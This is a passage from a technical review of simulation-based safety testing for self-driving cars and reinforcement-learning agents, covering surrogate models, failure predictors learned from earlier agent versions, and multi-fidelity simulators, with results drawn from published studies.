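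The surrogate would need a false-alarm rate below 0.08% to reduce the number of simulator runs by a factor of 1,000 at the same recall. The Gaussian-process loop avoids part of this problem because it has no separate training stage. Each run both tests the system and improves the surrogate, and after finding one failure, the loop can find more near it.

The 20 missed failures are a more serious problem, because they may share a cause that the surrogate has never seen. A tester can check for missed failures by running a random sample of the unflagged candidates. About one in 471 of them fails, so 500 extra runs would find about one on average, with a 35% chance of finding none. Without this check, the tester would count 80 failures among 10,000 candidates and estimate the failure probability 20% too low.

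### Replacing only the detector

In *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation*, Sadeghi, Rogers and colleagues (2021) built a surrogate for the part of a driving system that finds vehicles and pedestrians in laser scans. For each object near the car, a small neural network takes inputs such as the object's true position, its size and how much of it other objects hide. The network outputs the probability that the detector would find the object and a normal distribution for the error in its position. The simulation samples a result from these distributions and passes it to the planning software, so it doesn't need a realistic laser scan.

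On a laptop processor, the detector took 1.5 s per frame and the surrogate took 0.017 s, about 90 times less. Using the surrogate cut the whole simulation's time per frame from 1.64 s to 0.087 s, a factor of about 20. The saving would be smaller if the detector ran on a GPU.

In one scenario, the car ahead suddenly changes lanes and reveals a parked car. The following car detected the parked car late and braked at full force, at the same moment with the surrogate as with the real detector. With perfect perception, it never used more than 9% of its braking power. With a simpler surrogate that added random position errors but never missed an object, it used at most 38%.

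The researchers then used a stronger detector and a much wider set of city and highway routes:

| | Real detector | Surrogate | Perfect perception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collisions with vehicles | 60 | 63 | 23 |
| Median time between collisions | 41 s | 63 s | 471 s |
| Average share of route completed | 82% | 94% | 91% |

Testing that assumed perfect perception would have missed more than half of the collisions. The surrogate reproduced the number of collisions, but the car completed more of its routes with it than with the real detector. Sadeghi and colleagues attribute this to false detections by the real detector, which sometimes reported street furniture as an obstacle and disrupted the car's planning. The surrogate can only detect or miss objects that exist, so it can't reveal failures such as braking for something that isn't there.

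A detector surrogate can also be accurate on average and still give false confidence. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) tuned two planners until neither collided in 100 random samples from such a surrogate in each of five scenarios. They then searched for detection errors that would cause a crash and found them in every scenario. In a left turn, one crash involved only a single missed detection out of 390 and position errors that averaged 6 cm.

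Most of these error sequences scored better on standard measures of detection quality than 99% of the detector's ordinary output. The surrogate also assigned them high likelihoods. But small random changes to the errors often prevented the crashes, so each failure occupies only a small region among the possible errors. The total probability of these regions is unknown. The original 100 samples show only that collisions occurred in less than about 3% of runs, with 95% confidence.

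### Surrogates that supply gradients

A search can use a gradient to adjust every disturbance at once, but high-fidelity simulators rarely provide one. A tester can estimate the gradient by changing one disturbance at a time, which takes an extra run for each disturbance.

A simple motion model provides the same information from a formula. For example, if a pedestrian's acceleration can change every 0.1 s for 3 s, there are 30 disturbances. At each step, the velocity grows by the acceleration times 0.1 s, and the position by the velocity times 0.1 s. Raising the first acceleration by 1 m/s² then moves the pedestrian's final position by 0.29 m, while raising the last one has no effect on it. A computer can work out all 30 effects in one backward pass through the formula, whereas getting them from the simulator would take 31 runs.

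KING, which Niklas Hanselmann and colleagues published in 2022, uses this idea to generate dangerous traffic. It differentiates through a simple model of how vehicles move. Sadeghi and colleagues describe such gradients as approximate. STRIVE, which Davis Rempe and colleagues published the same year, searches inside a learned model of traffic. It adjusts the numbers from which the model generates the vehicles' paths, rather than the paths themselves, which helps keep the traffic similar to the model's training data.

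These gradients reflect only what the surrogate includes, so a motion model's gradients can't guide the search to a failure of the detector. The tester also has to run the resulting scenario in the full simulator, because the real driving software may react differently.

Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, took the opposite approach and treated the whole driving system as a black box. AdvSim starts from a recorded traffic scene, changes another vehicle's path, edits the laser scans to match and runs the full driving software. The researchers compared several search methods on one driving system:

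| Search method | Runs per scene | Scenes with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| None (original scenes) | none | 8.5% |
| Bayesian optimization | 75 | 28.5% |
| Random steps | 100 | 14.7% |
| Estimated gradients, reusing earlier estimates | 100 | 14.6% |
| Estimated gradients | 400 | 19.1% |
| Genetic algorithm | 1,600 | 23.3% |

Bayesian optimization found the most collisions with the fewest runs. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the small number of parameters and to a score that changes abruptly, which makes gradients hard to estimate from runs. The comparison does not include gradients from a motion model like KING's, so it doesn't show whether that approach is better or worse than Bayesian optimization.

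Each run also took unusually little GPU time, about 3 seconds. AdvSim kept the car on its recorded path while generating the laser scans, so it had to recalculate only the parts of each scan that had changed. The driving system then made a single five-second plan, and a collision along that plan counted as a failure. A car on the road updates its plan constantly and might avoid some of these collisions.

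### Accuracy where data are scarce

A surrogate learns mostly from safe runs, but its predictions matter most near failures, so it can be accurate overall and still estimate the failure probability poorly. In one of the artificial problems that Moss and colleagues used, a surrogate fitted to evenly spread scenarios classified 99.2% of the space correctly, yet its estimate of the failure probability was off by 45%. Failures filled about a third of the space, but nearly all of them were extremely unlikely under p(x). The estimate depended on a short stretch of the failure boundary where the most likely failures were, and the surrogate had little data there.

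Rare failures also distort the usual measures of a classifier. If 2% of runs fail, a surrogate that always predicts success is 98% accurate but finds no failures. *Surrogate Reloaded*, a bachelor's thesis by Montero González (2025), studied a parking agent with this failure rate, using 8,790 runs recorded during the agent's training. It compared an ordinary neural network with a Bayesian one, which learns a range of plausible values for each of its weights. The Bayesian network was not significantly better on two standard measures of how well a classifier separates failures from safe runs. But when each network guided an evolutionary search, the search using the Bayesian one found 27.8% more failures over 50 experiments.

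Developers often compensate for the rarity of failures in training data by repeating known failures, giving them more weight, or adding slightly altered copies. Montero González tried all three. These methods help a surrogate recognize failures like those in the data, but they add no information about failure modes missing from the data.

A Gaussian process can be overconfident for the same reason. Suppose the crosswalk detector has the earlier blind spot between 22 and 23 m, and the tester has run the simulator at 20 and 25 m, getting safe scores of +4.4 and +9.4. With the earlier kernel, the model predicts +6.8 at 22.5 m with a standard deviation of 3.5, which puts the chance of failure there at about 3%, but the car always fails at that distance. The standard deviation is too small because the kernel assumes that scores 2.5 m apart are strongly correlated. A shorter correlation distance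 would increase the uncertainty between the two runs, but the search would then need more runs to cover the same range.

### Surrogates with many parameters

The runway test had two parameters, and several parts of the method become impractical with more. With five parameters, the grid would need about 31 trillion points, and Moss and colleagues recommend adaptive sampling instead. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of runs, so fitting 100,000 runs takes a million times longer than fitting 1,000, and the covariance matrix alone takes up about 80 gigabytes.

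A deeper problem is that scenarios lie farther apart as the number of parameters grows. If each of d parameters ranges from 0 to 1, two random scenarios are typically about √(d/6) apart, which is 0.6 for two parameters and 4.1 for 100. If the correlation between scores falls as exp(−2 × distance), it is about 0.3 for a typical pair with two parameters but only 0.0003 with 100, so a past run provides almost no information about a new scenario. The prediction then returns to the tester's initial guess, and the acquisition rule has little information for choosing the next run. A kernel with a longer range keeps past runs informative, but only if the score actually changes that slowly.

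AdvSim's results may reflect this difficulty. The collision rate rose from 32.0% to 33.5% when the search could change the paths of two vehicles instead of one, but it fell to 26.9% with five, although more vehicles should offer more ways to cause a crash. Wang and colleagues suggest that physically plausible combinations of paths were harder to find among the limited number they had sampled.

Testers can sometimes avoid the problem by describing a scenario with fewer numbers. AdvSim does this by allowing only paths that a vehicle could physically drive. A detector surrogate handles one object at a time, so its number of inputs does not grow with the number of objects in the scene or the length of the run. Testers can also use the surrogate to adapt an importance-sampling proposal, as Gao and Karniadakis did. If testers then run the full simulator on the final samples and apply the usual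 weights, an inaccurate surrogate makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as the proposal can produce every possible failure.

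## Failure predictors learned from weaker versions of the system

A surrogate that predicts failures needs failures to learn from, and a finished system provides very few. If runs are scored only as pass or fail, the surrogate can't learn from near misses instead. But weaker versions of the same system, such as those from partway through its training, fail much more often, and the developer has usually run them already.

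In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind trained a failure predictor on weaker versions of the agent being tested. They tested two kinds of agent trained by reinforcement learning. One drove a car alone around randomly generated tracks and failed if it hit a wall. The other kept a simulated humanoid body standing and failed if it fell. After about 300,000 training runs, the typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 runs. Fitting a proposal to the finished agent's own failures, as the cross-entropy method does, would have taken more runs than training the agent did.

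### Learning from the training runs

For each run during training, the researchers recorded the starting situation x, the version of the agent θ, and whether the run failed. θ describes how far training had progressed and, for the humanoid, how much random noise was added to the agent's actions to make it try new behavior. The researchers then trained a neural network to predict the chance of failure from x and θ. With θ set to the finished agent, the network predicts the chance of failure, f(x), from any starting situation without running the simulator.

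The researchers left out the beginning of training, when an agent fails nearly everywhere, and kept the last 150,000 driving runs and 200,000 humanoid runs. For a new situation, the humanoid predictor averages the outcomes of the 32 most similar ones in the data. If none is very similar, its prediction moves toward 50%, so the search also tries unfamiliar situations.

To find a failure, the tester:

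1. draws many situations from the disturbance model (1,000 for driving and 10,000 for the humanoid) without running them
2. runs the agent in the one with the highest f(x)
3. starts again with a new set if the agent doesn't fail.

Drawing a new set each time means a wrong prediction wastes only one run. If f were exact, the fastest strategy would instead be to repeat the most dangerous situation until the agent failed.

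The table shows the average number of runs needed to find a failure, as the median over five agents with the range in brackets.

| Agent | Failure predictor | Replaying training failures | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 5 (3–11) | found none | 1,000 (200–2,700) |
| Humanoid | 33 (19–56) | 10,000 (9,000–220,000) | 110,000 (60,000–180,000) |

Replaying means running the finished agent in the situations where it failed during training, starting with the most recent failures that involved the least noise. It needs no predictor, and on the humanoid it was about 11 times as fast as random testing. But an agent can learn to handle the situations it has failed in and still fail in others like them. One humanoid agent passed every replayed situation, so the tester had to go back to random testing. The driving agents had trained on harder tracks than those in the test, so fewer than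 20 of their training failures could occur in the test. When those situations were replayed, the agents didn't fail in any of them.

The predictor reduced total time by a smaller factor than it reduced the number of runs, because training it also took time. On the humanoid, random testing took 77 hours to find a failure. The predictor took 70 minutes to train and 6 minutes to find one, which made it 61 times faster overall. For driving, it was 27 times faster.

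These results are from 2018 and cover small agents in fast simulators, where a humanoid run took about 2.5 seconds. At 30 seconds per run, random testing would take 38 days and the predictor about an hour and a half, which is roughly 600 times faster. But this comparison leaves out the 200,000 humanoid training runs, which would take 69 days on one machine at 30 seconds each. A driving system that learned from recorded human driving may never have made such runs.

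### Estimating the failure probability

The same predictor can guide importance sampling. The tester draws situations from the disturbance model, accepts each with probability √f(x), and runs the agent only in the accepted ones. A failure counts as 1/√f(x) and any other run as 0. The tester averages these values and multiplies the result by the mean of √f(x) over many situations drawn from the disturbance model, whether or not they were accepted. Computing that mean takes no simulator runs. The predictor f(x) must be above zero wherever the agent can fail.

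The square root is there because x no longer determines the outcome. It fixes only the start of the run, and the agent and the simulator add randomness that the tester can't control. If f* is the true chance of failure in each situation, the variance of the estimate depends on the proposal q through

∫ p(x)² f*(x)/q(x) dx ≥ (∫ p(x) √f*(x) dx)²

The inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz, and the two sides are equal when q(x) is proportional to p(x)√f*(x). If every situation either always leads to failure or never does, then √f*(x) = f*(x), and this q is the ideal proposal q* from the section on sampling.

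For example, suppose the agent always fails in one of every 1,000 situations drawn from p(x), fails 1% of the time in one of every ten, and never fails in the rest. The first two kinds of situation each contribute 0.001 to a failure probability of 0.002. A proposal proportional to p(x)f*(x) puts half its runs into situations where failure is certain. The square-root rule puts ten of every 11 runs into the situations where the outcome is uncertain. It needs about 2,900 runs to estimate the failure probability with a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 4,950 for the other proposal and 49,900 for random testing.

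Uesato and colleagues counted the runs needed to get within a factor of three of the true failure probability with 95% confidence. The predictor reduced this number from 11,000 to 750 for driving, about 14 times fewer, and from 510,000 to 15,000 for the humanoid, 34 times fewer. These gains are much smaller than those for finding a failure, because a search needs only one failure, while estimating the probability requires sampling every kind of failure that matters.

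The researchers also used the estimates to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid agent. Random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those versions. Using the predictor-guided estimates, the researchers picked a version more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing. Reliability rose and fell during training, so the version they picked was not simply the last one.

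### Later work with training logs

Biagiola and Tonella (2023), in *Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with Surrogate Models*, developed the approach into a tool called Indago. It takes situations in which the agent failed during training and changes them step by step to raise the predicted chance of failure. For example, a parking agent may have learned to handle a layout it once failed on, but fail again if the car starts facing the other way. On a parking agent, a walking humanoid and a small self-driving car, Indago found 50% more failures overall than Uesato and colleagues' method of picking the highest-scoring random candidates.

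Its predictors were not very accurate. For the driving agent, three out of four predicted failures in held-out training data were false alarms, and the predictor missed about seven out of eight real failures. The researchers had deliberately favored few false alarms over few misses, which suits a search for any failure but not an estimate of failure probability. When they made the training tasks easier, only 17 parking failures and 13 driving failures remained after they discarded the early runs. They then trained the predictor on a graded score instead, such as how long the car took to park.

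Searching for the highest predicted chance of failure can also lead to mode collapse. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) added a second goal of making each new test differ from those already selected. The search then found up to 83% more distinct failures than Indago in driving and up to 40% more in parking.

*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses more of the training log than earlier predictors, which learn only from the starting situation and the outcome. It also uses what the agent observed and did at every step to train a world model, a network that predicts the next observation, the agent's next action and whether the run is about to end in failure. It then uses this model to generate several imagined runs from a new situation and averages their predicted outcomes.

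The researchers scored 3,000 candidates using the average of ten trained models and ran the 50 with the highest scores. The table shows how many failures were new, meaning they did not appear in the training log.

| Agent | DreamTest | Ordinary classifier | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 6.6 | 2.7 | 0.5 |
| Humanoid | 21.5 | 14.3 | at most 4.0 |
| Driving | 12.2 | 6.4 | at most 0.7 |

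Replaying training failures scores zero by this definition, and starting a search from them can have nearly the same effect. One evolutionary search that started from known driving failures found 37 failures, of which about 33 were exact repeats.

Training ten world models for the driving agent takes about ten hours. In that time, a tester could do roughly 1,000 random runs in the simulator, which might find up to 14 failures, about as many as DreamTest found. With a simulator this fast, training the models saves time only if the tester uses them more than once, though it could save time on the first use if the simulator were slower.

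### Do weak and strong versions fail alike?

All of these methods assume that the finished system fails in situations similar to those that defeated its weaker versions. Uesato and colleagues illustrate the ideal case with a formula:

f*(x, θ) = g(x) · h(θ)

Here g(x) describes how hard a situation is, and h(θ) describes how error-prone a version is. If an early version fails once in 100 runs and the finished one once in 100,000, the early version provides 1,000 times as many failures to learn g from for the same number of runs. Even a large error in the predictor's estimate of h multiplies all the predictions for the finished system by the same number, so it changes neither their order nor the proposal distribution.

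The formula works poorly when a system develops a new way to fail as it improves. Suppose an early version of a driving system stops for everyone standing near a crosswalk. The finished version has learned to drive past people who seem to be waiting, and occasionally hits one who steps out. The early version never hit anyone in this situation, so the predictor might estimate a one-in-a-million chance of failure. A search that runs only the highest-scoring candidate out of 10,000 will almost never run this one. The estimator accepts only one in 1,000 such situations, so most of its estimates will be too low. The humanoid predictor's caution about unfamiliar situations wouldn't help, because the training data contain plenty of people who waited at the curb and were never hit. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is insufficient if the finished agent's failures look nothing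 like the earlier ones.

Xu and colleagues ran the finished agent in thousands of situations from the training logs, which tests the assumption directly. The percentages below are calculated from their counts.

| Agent | Training failures that failed again | Training passes that now failed | Share of the finished agent's failures that were new |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | 40% | 0.5% | 30% |
| Humanoid | 41% | 4% | 57% |
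| Driving | 62% | 6% | 44% |

The finished agent was about 10 to 90 times as likely to fail in a situation that had caused a failure in training as in one that had not. But 30% to 57% of its failures were in situations that an earlier version had passed. Some of these changes from passing to failing are due to chance, because the humanoid and driving simulators don't always give the same result twice and the researchers ran each situation only once. These agents also still failed in 1.4% to 12.8% of the situations, so the data provide little evidence about systems that fail once in 100,000 runs.

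### Difficulty models at Waymo

The self-driving car company Waymo has tried the idea with much larger systems. Its engineers regularly test new versions of the planning software by simulating them on short segments of recorded driving. *Embedding Synthetic Off-Policy Experience for Autonomous Driving via Zero-Shot Curricula* (Bronstein, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2022) used these simulations to train a difficulty model on 5,600 collisions and near misses and 80,000 safe runs. The model receives only the recorded segment, not the planner version, so it learns what was hard for several planners. The collision rate of a substantially different planner, which had learned by imitating expert driving, rose clearly with the difficulty score.

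A later test at Waymo had the opposite result. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024) used a similar difficulty model, trained on earlier planner versions, as a baseline for its own method. Of 44,911 segments, 1% counted as failures, and each method selected about 2,250 segments (5%) to run. The difficulty model found 5.1% of the failures and random selection found 4.8%, so the model's scores were of almost no use for finding failures.

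The difficulty model was probably no better than plain random testing at estimating the failure rate, either. Its estimate had a relative variance of 0.054, compared with 0.135 for the random baseline, but that baseline gave the segments random scores and sampled according to them, which adds noise. By the formula for random testing, 2,250 equally likely draws would have a relative variance of about 0.044.

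The failures were predictable, since a Gaussian process fitted to 50 random runs of the current planner found 37% of them with the same selection budget. Different definitions of failure may be part of the explanation. The 2022 model learned to predict collisions and near misses for which the planner was responsible, while the 2024 test counted segments with a short time to collision, regardless of who was responsible.

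The way the test used the scores may also have mattered. Uesato and colleagues ran only the top candidate out of thousands, while the Waymo test sampled segments at random, favoring those with higher scores. If the scores were distributed like the 2022 model's and segments were drawn in proportion to them, the test would have found only about 18% of the failures even if all of them had been in the highest-scoring tenth of segments, though that is still far more than 5.1%.

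Another possible reason is that Waymo's engineers look for each version's failures and fix them before the next release. The remaining failures are then more likely to occur in situations that earlier versions handled well or that nobody had tested. Reinforcement learning removes rare failures much less thoroughly because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, an agent training on random situations has too few failures to learn to avoid them. The same weaknesses can therefore persist from one version to the next. If this explanation is right, failure predictors work best when nobody has debugged the system between the version they learned from and the version they are applied to.

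Developers can also reuse a learned adversary instead of a failure predictor. *Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020) carries over the adversary's estimates of how useful each disturbance is in each state, and adjusts them when the new system differs from the old one. In simple grid-world and driving tests, this made the search more efficient than starting from scratch. But reusing an adversary also depends on the versions having related weaknesses. A developer can check for these by running the new version in a few hundred situations where the old one failed and in as many random ones. If the new version doesn't fail clearly more often in the first group, the old data are unlikely to help.

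## Combining cheap and expensive simulators

Data from old versions of a system help only if the new version shares their weaknesses. A multi-fidelity search instead tests the current version and saves time by making some of its runs in a fast, low-fidelity simulator. It keeps the slow, high-fidelity simulator for runs where realism is likely to change the result. The low-fidelity simulator can be a separate program, or the high-fidelity one with a lower frame rate, plainer graphics or fewer repeats.

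### False alarms and missed failures

A multi-fidelity search treats the high-fidelity simulator's results as the truth. A *false alarm* is a failure that occurs only in the low-fidelity simulator, and a *missed failure* is one that occurs only in the high-fidelity simulator.

Suppose a low-fidelity crosswalk simulator lets the driving software act only every 0.5 s. Braking can start up to 0.5 s late, so a car at 11.2 m/s travels up to 5.6 m farther before it stops. If a pedestrian steps out 18 m ahead, the car may hit them in this simulator, although it stops 3.4 m short in the high-fidelity one. Rejecting this false alarm takes one high-fidelity run. The false alarm does more harm when the failure score guides the search, because the search then generates more scenarios like it.

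A simulator without an object detector misses every failure that dark clothing causes. A missed failure uses no extra computing time, but testers rarely rerun a scenario that passed, so the failure stays in the system. Sorokin and colleagues consider missed failures the more serious error.

One study ran 592 scenarios in both a cheap and an expensive simulator. The results matched in 78.5% of scenarios for one driving system and 62.3% for another, but nearly all of these matches were safe runs. Only 1.7% of the scenarios failed in both simulators, which is fewer than one in ten of those that failed in at least one. A cheap simulator can therefore be useless for finding failures despite a high agreement rate, just as a surrogate can be despite high overall accuracy.

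### When a cheap simulator pays

In the simplest scheme, the tester runs every candidate in the cheap simulator and reruns the failures in the expensive one. The calculation is the same as for screening with a surrogate, with one more term because cheap runs also take time. Let c be the cost of a cheap run as a fraction of an expensive one, and P the share of candidates that fail in the expensive simulator. The cheap simulator catches a share r of these failures and raises a false alarm on a share f of the safe candidates. Compared with random testing in the expensive simulator, the scheme reduces the cost per failure by a factor of

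r / (c + rP + f(1 − P))

For a system that fails once in 1,000 runs, this gives:

| Speed of the cheap simulator | Failures it catches | False-alarm rate | Reduction in cost per failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 times as fast | 80% | 1% | 38 times |
| 100 times as fast | 80% | 5% | 13 times |
| 4 times as fast | 80% | 1% | 3.1 times |
| 1.8 times as fast | 80% | 1% | 1.4 times |
| 4 times as fast | 20% | 1% | 0.8 times (a loss) |

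When failures are rare, the scheme saves time only if r is larger than c + f. For example, a simulator that is four times as fast and has a false-alarm rate of 1% has to catch more than 26% of the failures.

A tester can also use a cheap simulator that is often wrong, by learning how its results differ from those of the expensive one. Gong, Feng and Pan (2022), in *An adaptive multi-fidelity sampling framework for safety analysis*, write the expensive simulator's score for a scenario x as

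expensive score(x) = cheap score(x) + difference(x)

and fit a Gaussian process to each term on the right. If the difference changes smoothly from one scenario to the next, a few expensive runs are enough to learn it, and the model can then correct the cheap results everywhere else.

One experiment tested how good the cheap simulator has to be. In the scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the car, and a gap below 3 m counts as an accident. Two parameters vary, the gap and the speed difference at the moment of the cut-in, and their distribution comes from 414,770 recorded cut-ins. The expensive simulator calculates the car's motion every 0.2 s, and the cheap ones do so at longer intervals. The last column gives the computation needed to estimate the accident rate to within 10% in at least 70% of trials, measured in expensive runs.

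| Time step of the cheap simulator | Speed advantage | Error in accident rate if used alone | Cost of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cheap simulator | none | none | 82 |
| 0.5 s | 2.5 times | 8% | 42 |
| 1 s | 5 times | 19% | 38 |
| 2 s | 10 times | 25% | 39 |
| 5 s | 25 times | 217% | more than 60 |

The first three low-fidelity simulators halved the compute needed, even though the accident rates they gave when used alone were up to 25% off. The fastest one showed no clear gain by this measure. It produced false accidents in a region of safe scenarios, and the search had begun with 200 of its runs, so the model started with misleading data. The median trial still needed less compute to reach the target with it than without it (35 compared with 47). The search also relied on it less, making about four low-fidelity runs for each high-fidelity one, compared with eight when the time step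 was 2 s.

Most of the reduction in runs in this experiment came from the Gaussian process rather than the cheap simulator. Accidents occurred about once in 670 cut-ins, so random testing would need about 67,000 runs for a standard error of 10%. The Gaussian process reduced that to 82, and adding the cheap simulator reduced it further to about 40.

### The backward algorithm

When a tester replays a cheaply found failure in the expensive simulator, the run may end in a near miss. For example, the car brakes slightly earlier, and the same disturbances now leave half a meter between it and the pedestrian. A slightly different set of disturbances might still cause a collision. Mark Koren, Ahmed Nassar and Mykel Kochenderfer search for such failures in *Finding Failures in High-Fidelity Simulation using Adaptive Stress Testing*. They adapted the backward algorithm, which other researchers had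 used to learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge from a single demonstration:

1. Run adaptive stress testing in the cheap simulator until its adversary causes a failure.
2. Replay the disturbances from that failure in the expensive simulator and save the state at each time step.
3. Start new expensive runs from a saved state ten steps before the end, and train an adversary from there.
4. When a batch of runs contains a failure, move the starting point back four steps and continue training.
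5. Repeat until the starting point reaches the beginning of the run.

When the adversary starts near the end of the run, it has only a few choices to make before a possible collision, and each simulation is short. When the starting point moves back, the adversary has already learned the later steps and only has to learn the new ones. Its choices are partly random, which lets it depart from the original disturbances where the two simulators differ.

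The method also rejects false alarms. If the adversary reaches a training limit at one starting point without causing a failure, the method moves the starting point back anyway. After five such moves in a row, it discards the candidate. Because the earliest attempts use the shortest runs, the method can reject many false alarms with little computation.

The researchers tested the method on the crosswalk scenario with several differences between the simulators. They counted simulation steps instead of runs because the runs had different lengths. The adversary in the expensive simulator started either from scratch or, where possible, from the adversary trained in the cheap simulator.

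| What the cheap simulator changes | Cheap steps | Expensive steps without the method | With a new adversary | With the cheap simulator's adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time step of 0.5 s instead of 0.1 s | 25,600 | 44,800 | 19,760 | 15,230 |
| Positions, speeds and other state values rounded to one decimal | 57,200 | 46,800 | 13,320 | 2,840 |
| No filter to smooth the pedestrian's measured position | 112,000 | 44,800 | 18,600 | 2,750 |
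| No simulated laser scanner | 100,000 | 135,000 | 6,330 | not possible |

In the rounding case, which stands in for slightly different vehicle dynamics, the method cut the number of expensive steps by 94%. But it used more cheap steps than the ordinary search used expensive ones, so it saves time only if a cheap step is at least 1.3 times as fast as an expensive one. In the filter case, a cheap step has to be about 2.7 times as fast, and switching off a simple filter is unlikely to save that much time. In the time-step and laser-scanner cases, the method would save time even if cheap and expensive steps took equally long.

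The laser-scanner case had the largest difference between simulators. The high-fidelity simulator measured distances along 30 beams and used 10,000 particles, each a guess about part of the scene, to work out where objects were and how they were moving. The disturbances also differed. The high-fidelity simulator added a single noise value per time step to the beams that hit an object, so the researchers set this noise to zero when they replayed the failure from the low-fidelity simulator, then trained a new adversary. This training took 4.7% as many steps as the ordinary search. The exact savings are uncertain because reinforcement learning results can vary a lot between attempts and the table gives no measure of spread.

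Starting with the cheap simulator's adversary was faster than starting from scratch wherever the table allows a comparison. In other trials, the reused adversary found no failures, but a new one did. The researchers suspect that the reused adversary's choices had become too predictable for it to explore. They recommend trying the reused adversary first and starting from scratch if it fails.

They also tried the method on NVIDIA's DriveSim. After 265,450 steps in the cheap simulator, it found a failure in 4,060 DriveSim steps, which took ten hours, or about 9 s per step. The researchers didn't run an ordinary search for comparison, but if one had needed 44,800 steps, as in two of the other cases, it would have taken nearly five days. The system under test was still the simple car-following formula from the 2019 experiments, so the trial shows that the method can work in a slow industrial simulator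 but not that it can find failures in commercial driving software.

The method searches only near failures that the cheap simulator produces. If that simulator had no detector, the method would never find the dark-clothing failure, because the simulator would not produce a failure to start from. The researchers warn that, because of this bias, a failure probability calculated from the results could be a serious underestimate.

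### Passing information in both directions

In the backward algorithm, information passes only from the low-fidelity simulator to the high-fidelity one. *Black-Box Safety Validation of Autonomous Systems* (Beard and Baheri, 2022) describes MF-RL-falsify, an algorithm that passes information in both directions. Its adversary counts how often it has tried each action in each state and treats the result as known once the count is high enough. After a series of known situations, it moves to a higher-fidelity simulator. After a series of unknown ones, it moves back down to explore with less computation. Estimates learned in the high-fidelity simulator replace those from the low-fidelity one, so the adversary does not repeat the low-fidelity simulator's errors.

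The algorithm is also designed to avoid mode collapse, where the adversary keeps causing failures in the same way. When this happens, the algorithm finds the step where the best action is furthest ahead of the second best and lowers the reward for that action, which pushes the adversary toward other failures. When the reduction was large enough, this raised the number of failures by up to 15%.

Beard and Baheri tested the algorithm on a 4 × 4 grid, where the adversary tried to intercept the system under test. The high-fidelity simulator included puddles, in which a move succeeded only 20% of the time, while the low-fidelity simulator ignored their effect. Early in the search, the algorithm found up to six times as many failures per sample as a search using only the high-fidelity simulator. The advantage disappeared once the adversaries had finished learning.

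The algorithm works only if there are few enough states for the adversary to visit the same ones repeatedly. In a driving simulator with continuous positions and speeds, it would have the same problem as MORLOT's table of states.

### Waymo's Bayesian adaptive multifidelity sampling

Waymo's method uses many results that take little compute to predict failures across a large set of recorded situations. Sinha and colleagues tested it on the same 44,911 driving segments on which the difficulty model had found hardly more failures than random selection. Each segment had 32 simulated repeats in which the planner and the other road users could behave differently. They calculated the shortest time to collision in each repeat and scored the segment by the 25th percentile of the 32 values. A segment counted as a failure if its score was at most 0.43 s, a threshold they chose so that 1% of segments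 would fail.

The low-compute simulator was the same simulator, but it calculated the score from five randomly chosen repeats instead of 32, using 5/32 of the compute. Its errors therefore came mostly from chance, whereas a simulator with simpler physics or no cameras makes the same errors every time. Sinha and colleagues suggest that testers could also use a simplified planner or traffic that doesn't react to the car, but the experiment included neither.

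The method first turns each segment into 12 numbers, using neural networks that process top-down images of the scene. A Gaussian process predicts the full score from these numbers, and a second one models the error of the cheap score:

cheap score(x) = full score(x) + error(x)

Before any runs, the error has an expected value of zero. Suppose the standard deviation is 2 s for the full score and 0.6 s for the error. One cheap evaluation of a segment then reduces the standard deviation of its full score to about 0.57 s. A full evaluation removes the uncertainty but takes as much compute as six cheap ones. With thousands of segments, six rough scores are usually more useful than one exact score.

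To choose the next evaluation, the method calculates the probability p that each segment fails, according to the current model. It then averages p(1 − p) over all segments. This average is an upper limit on the variance of the estimated failure rate, and it is largest when the model is unsure about many segments. For every segment and both fidelity levels, the method calculates

(expected reduction in the average) / (cost of the evaluation)

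and picks the option with the highest value. For example, a full evaluation that reduces the average by 0.0010 has a value of 0.0010. A cheap one that reduces it by 0.0004 has a value of 0.0026, so the method would choose the cheap one.

The researchers trained the model on random segments equivalent to 20 full evaluations, and on two further batches equivalent to 15 full evaluations each. They then used its predictions to draw about 2,250 segments, 5% of the total, for full evaluation. The table compares the share of all failures found at this stage.

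| How the tester chose the 2,250 segments | Share of failures found |
|---|---|
| At random | 4.8% |
| Cross-entropy method | 9.6% |
| Gaussian process, random full evaluations | 36.8% |
| Gaussian process, chosen full evaluations | 38.8% |
| Gaussian process, random full and cheap evaluations | 46.0% |
| Waymo's method (chosen full and cheap evaluations) | 51.1% |

As in the cut-in experiment, the Gaussian process made the largest difference. Adding cheap evaluations raised the share by 9 to 12 percentage points, and choosing evaluations carefully raised it by 2 to 5. Testers would find about 80% of the failures by running only the 5% of segments with the highest predicted chance of failure. The experiment instead sampled segments at random, favoring those with high predictions, so that importance weights could give an unbiased estimate of the failure rate even if the model was wrong.

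The relative error of that failure rate was about 9%, compared with 21% for the same number of uniform random draws. The version with only full evaluations had an error of about 10%. Low-fidelity evaluations therefore helped the search find failures but made little difference to the estimate of their rate.

A failure rate of 1% is high for a finished driving system. Even at that rate, fifty random evaluations would include a failure less than half the time, so the model learned mainly from graded scores on safe segments. Sinha and colleagues say the method doesn't suit tests that return only pass or fail.

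Choosing runs by their value per unit cost also requires accurate costs. Shahrooei, Kochenderfer and Baheri (2024), in *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems*, apply the same principle to falsification with two or three simulators. Their search picks the run expected to provide the most information per unit cost about where the lowest score lies. They set the costs by hand in an earlier version, then replaced them with measured costs because a wrong cost directly changes which simulator the search picks.

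### SimFusion

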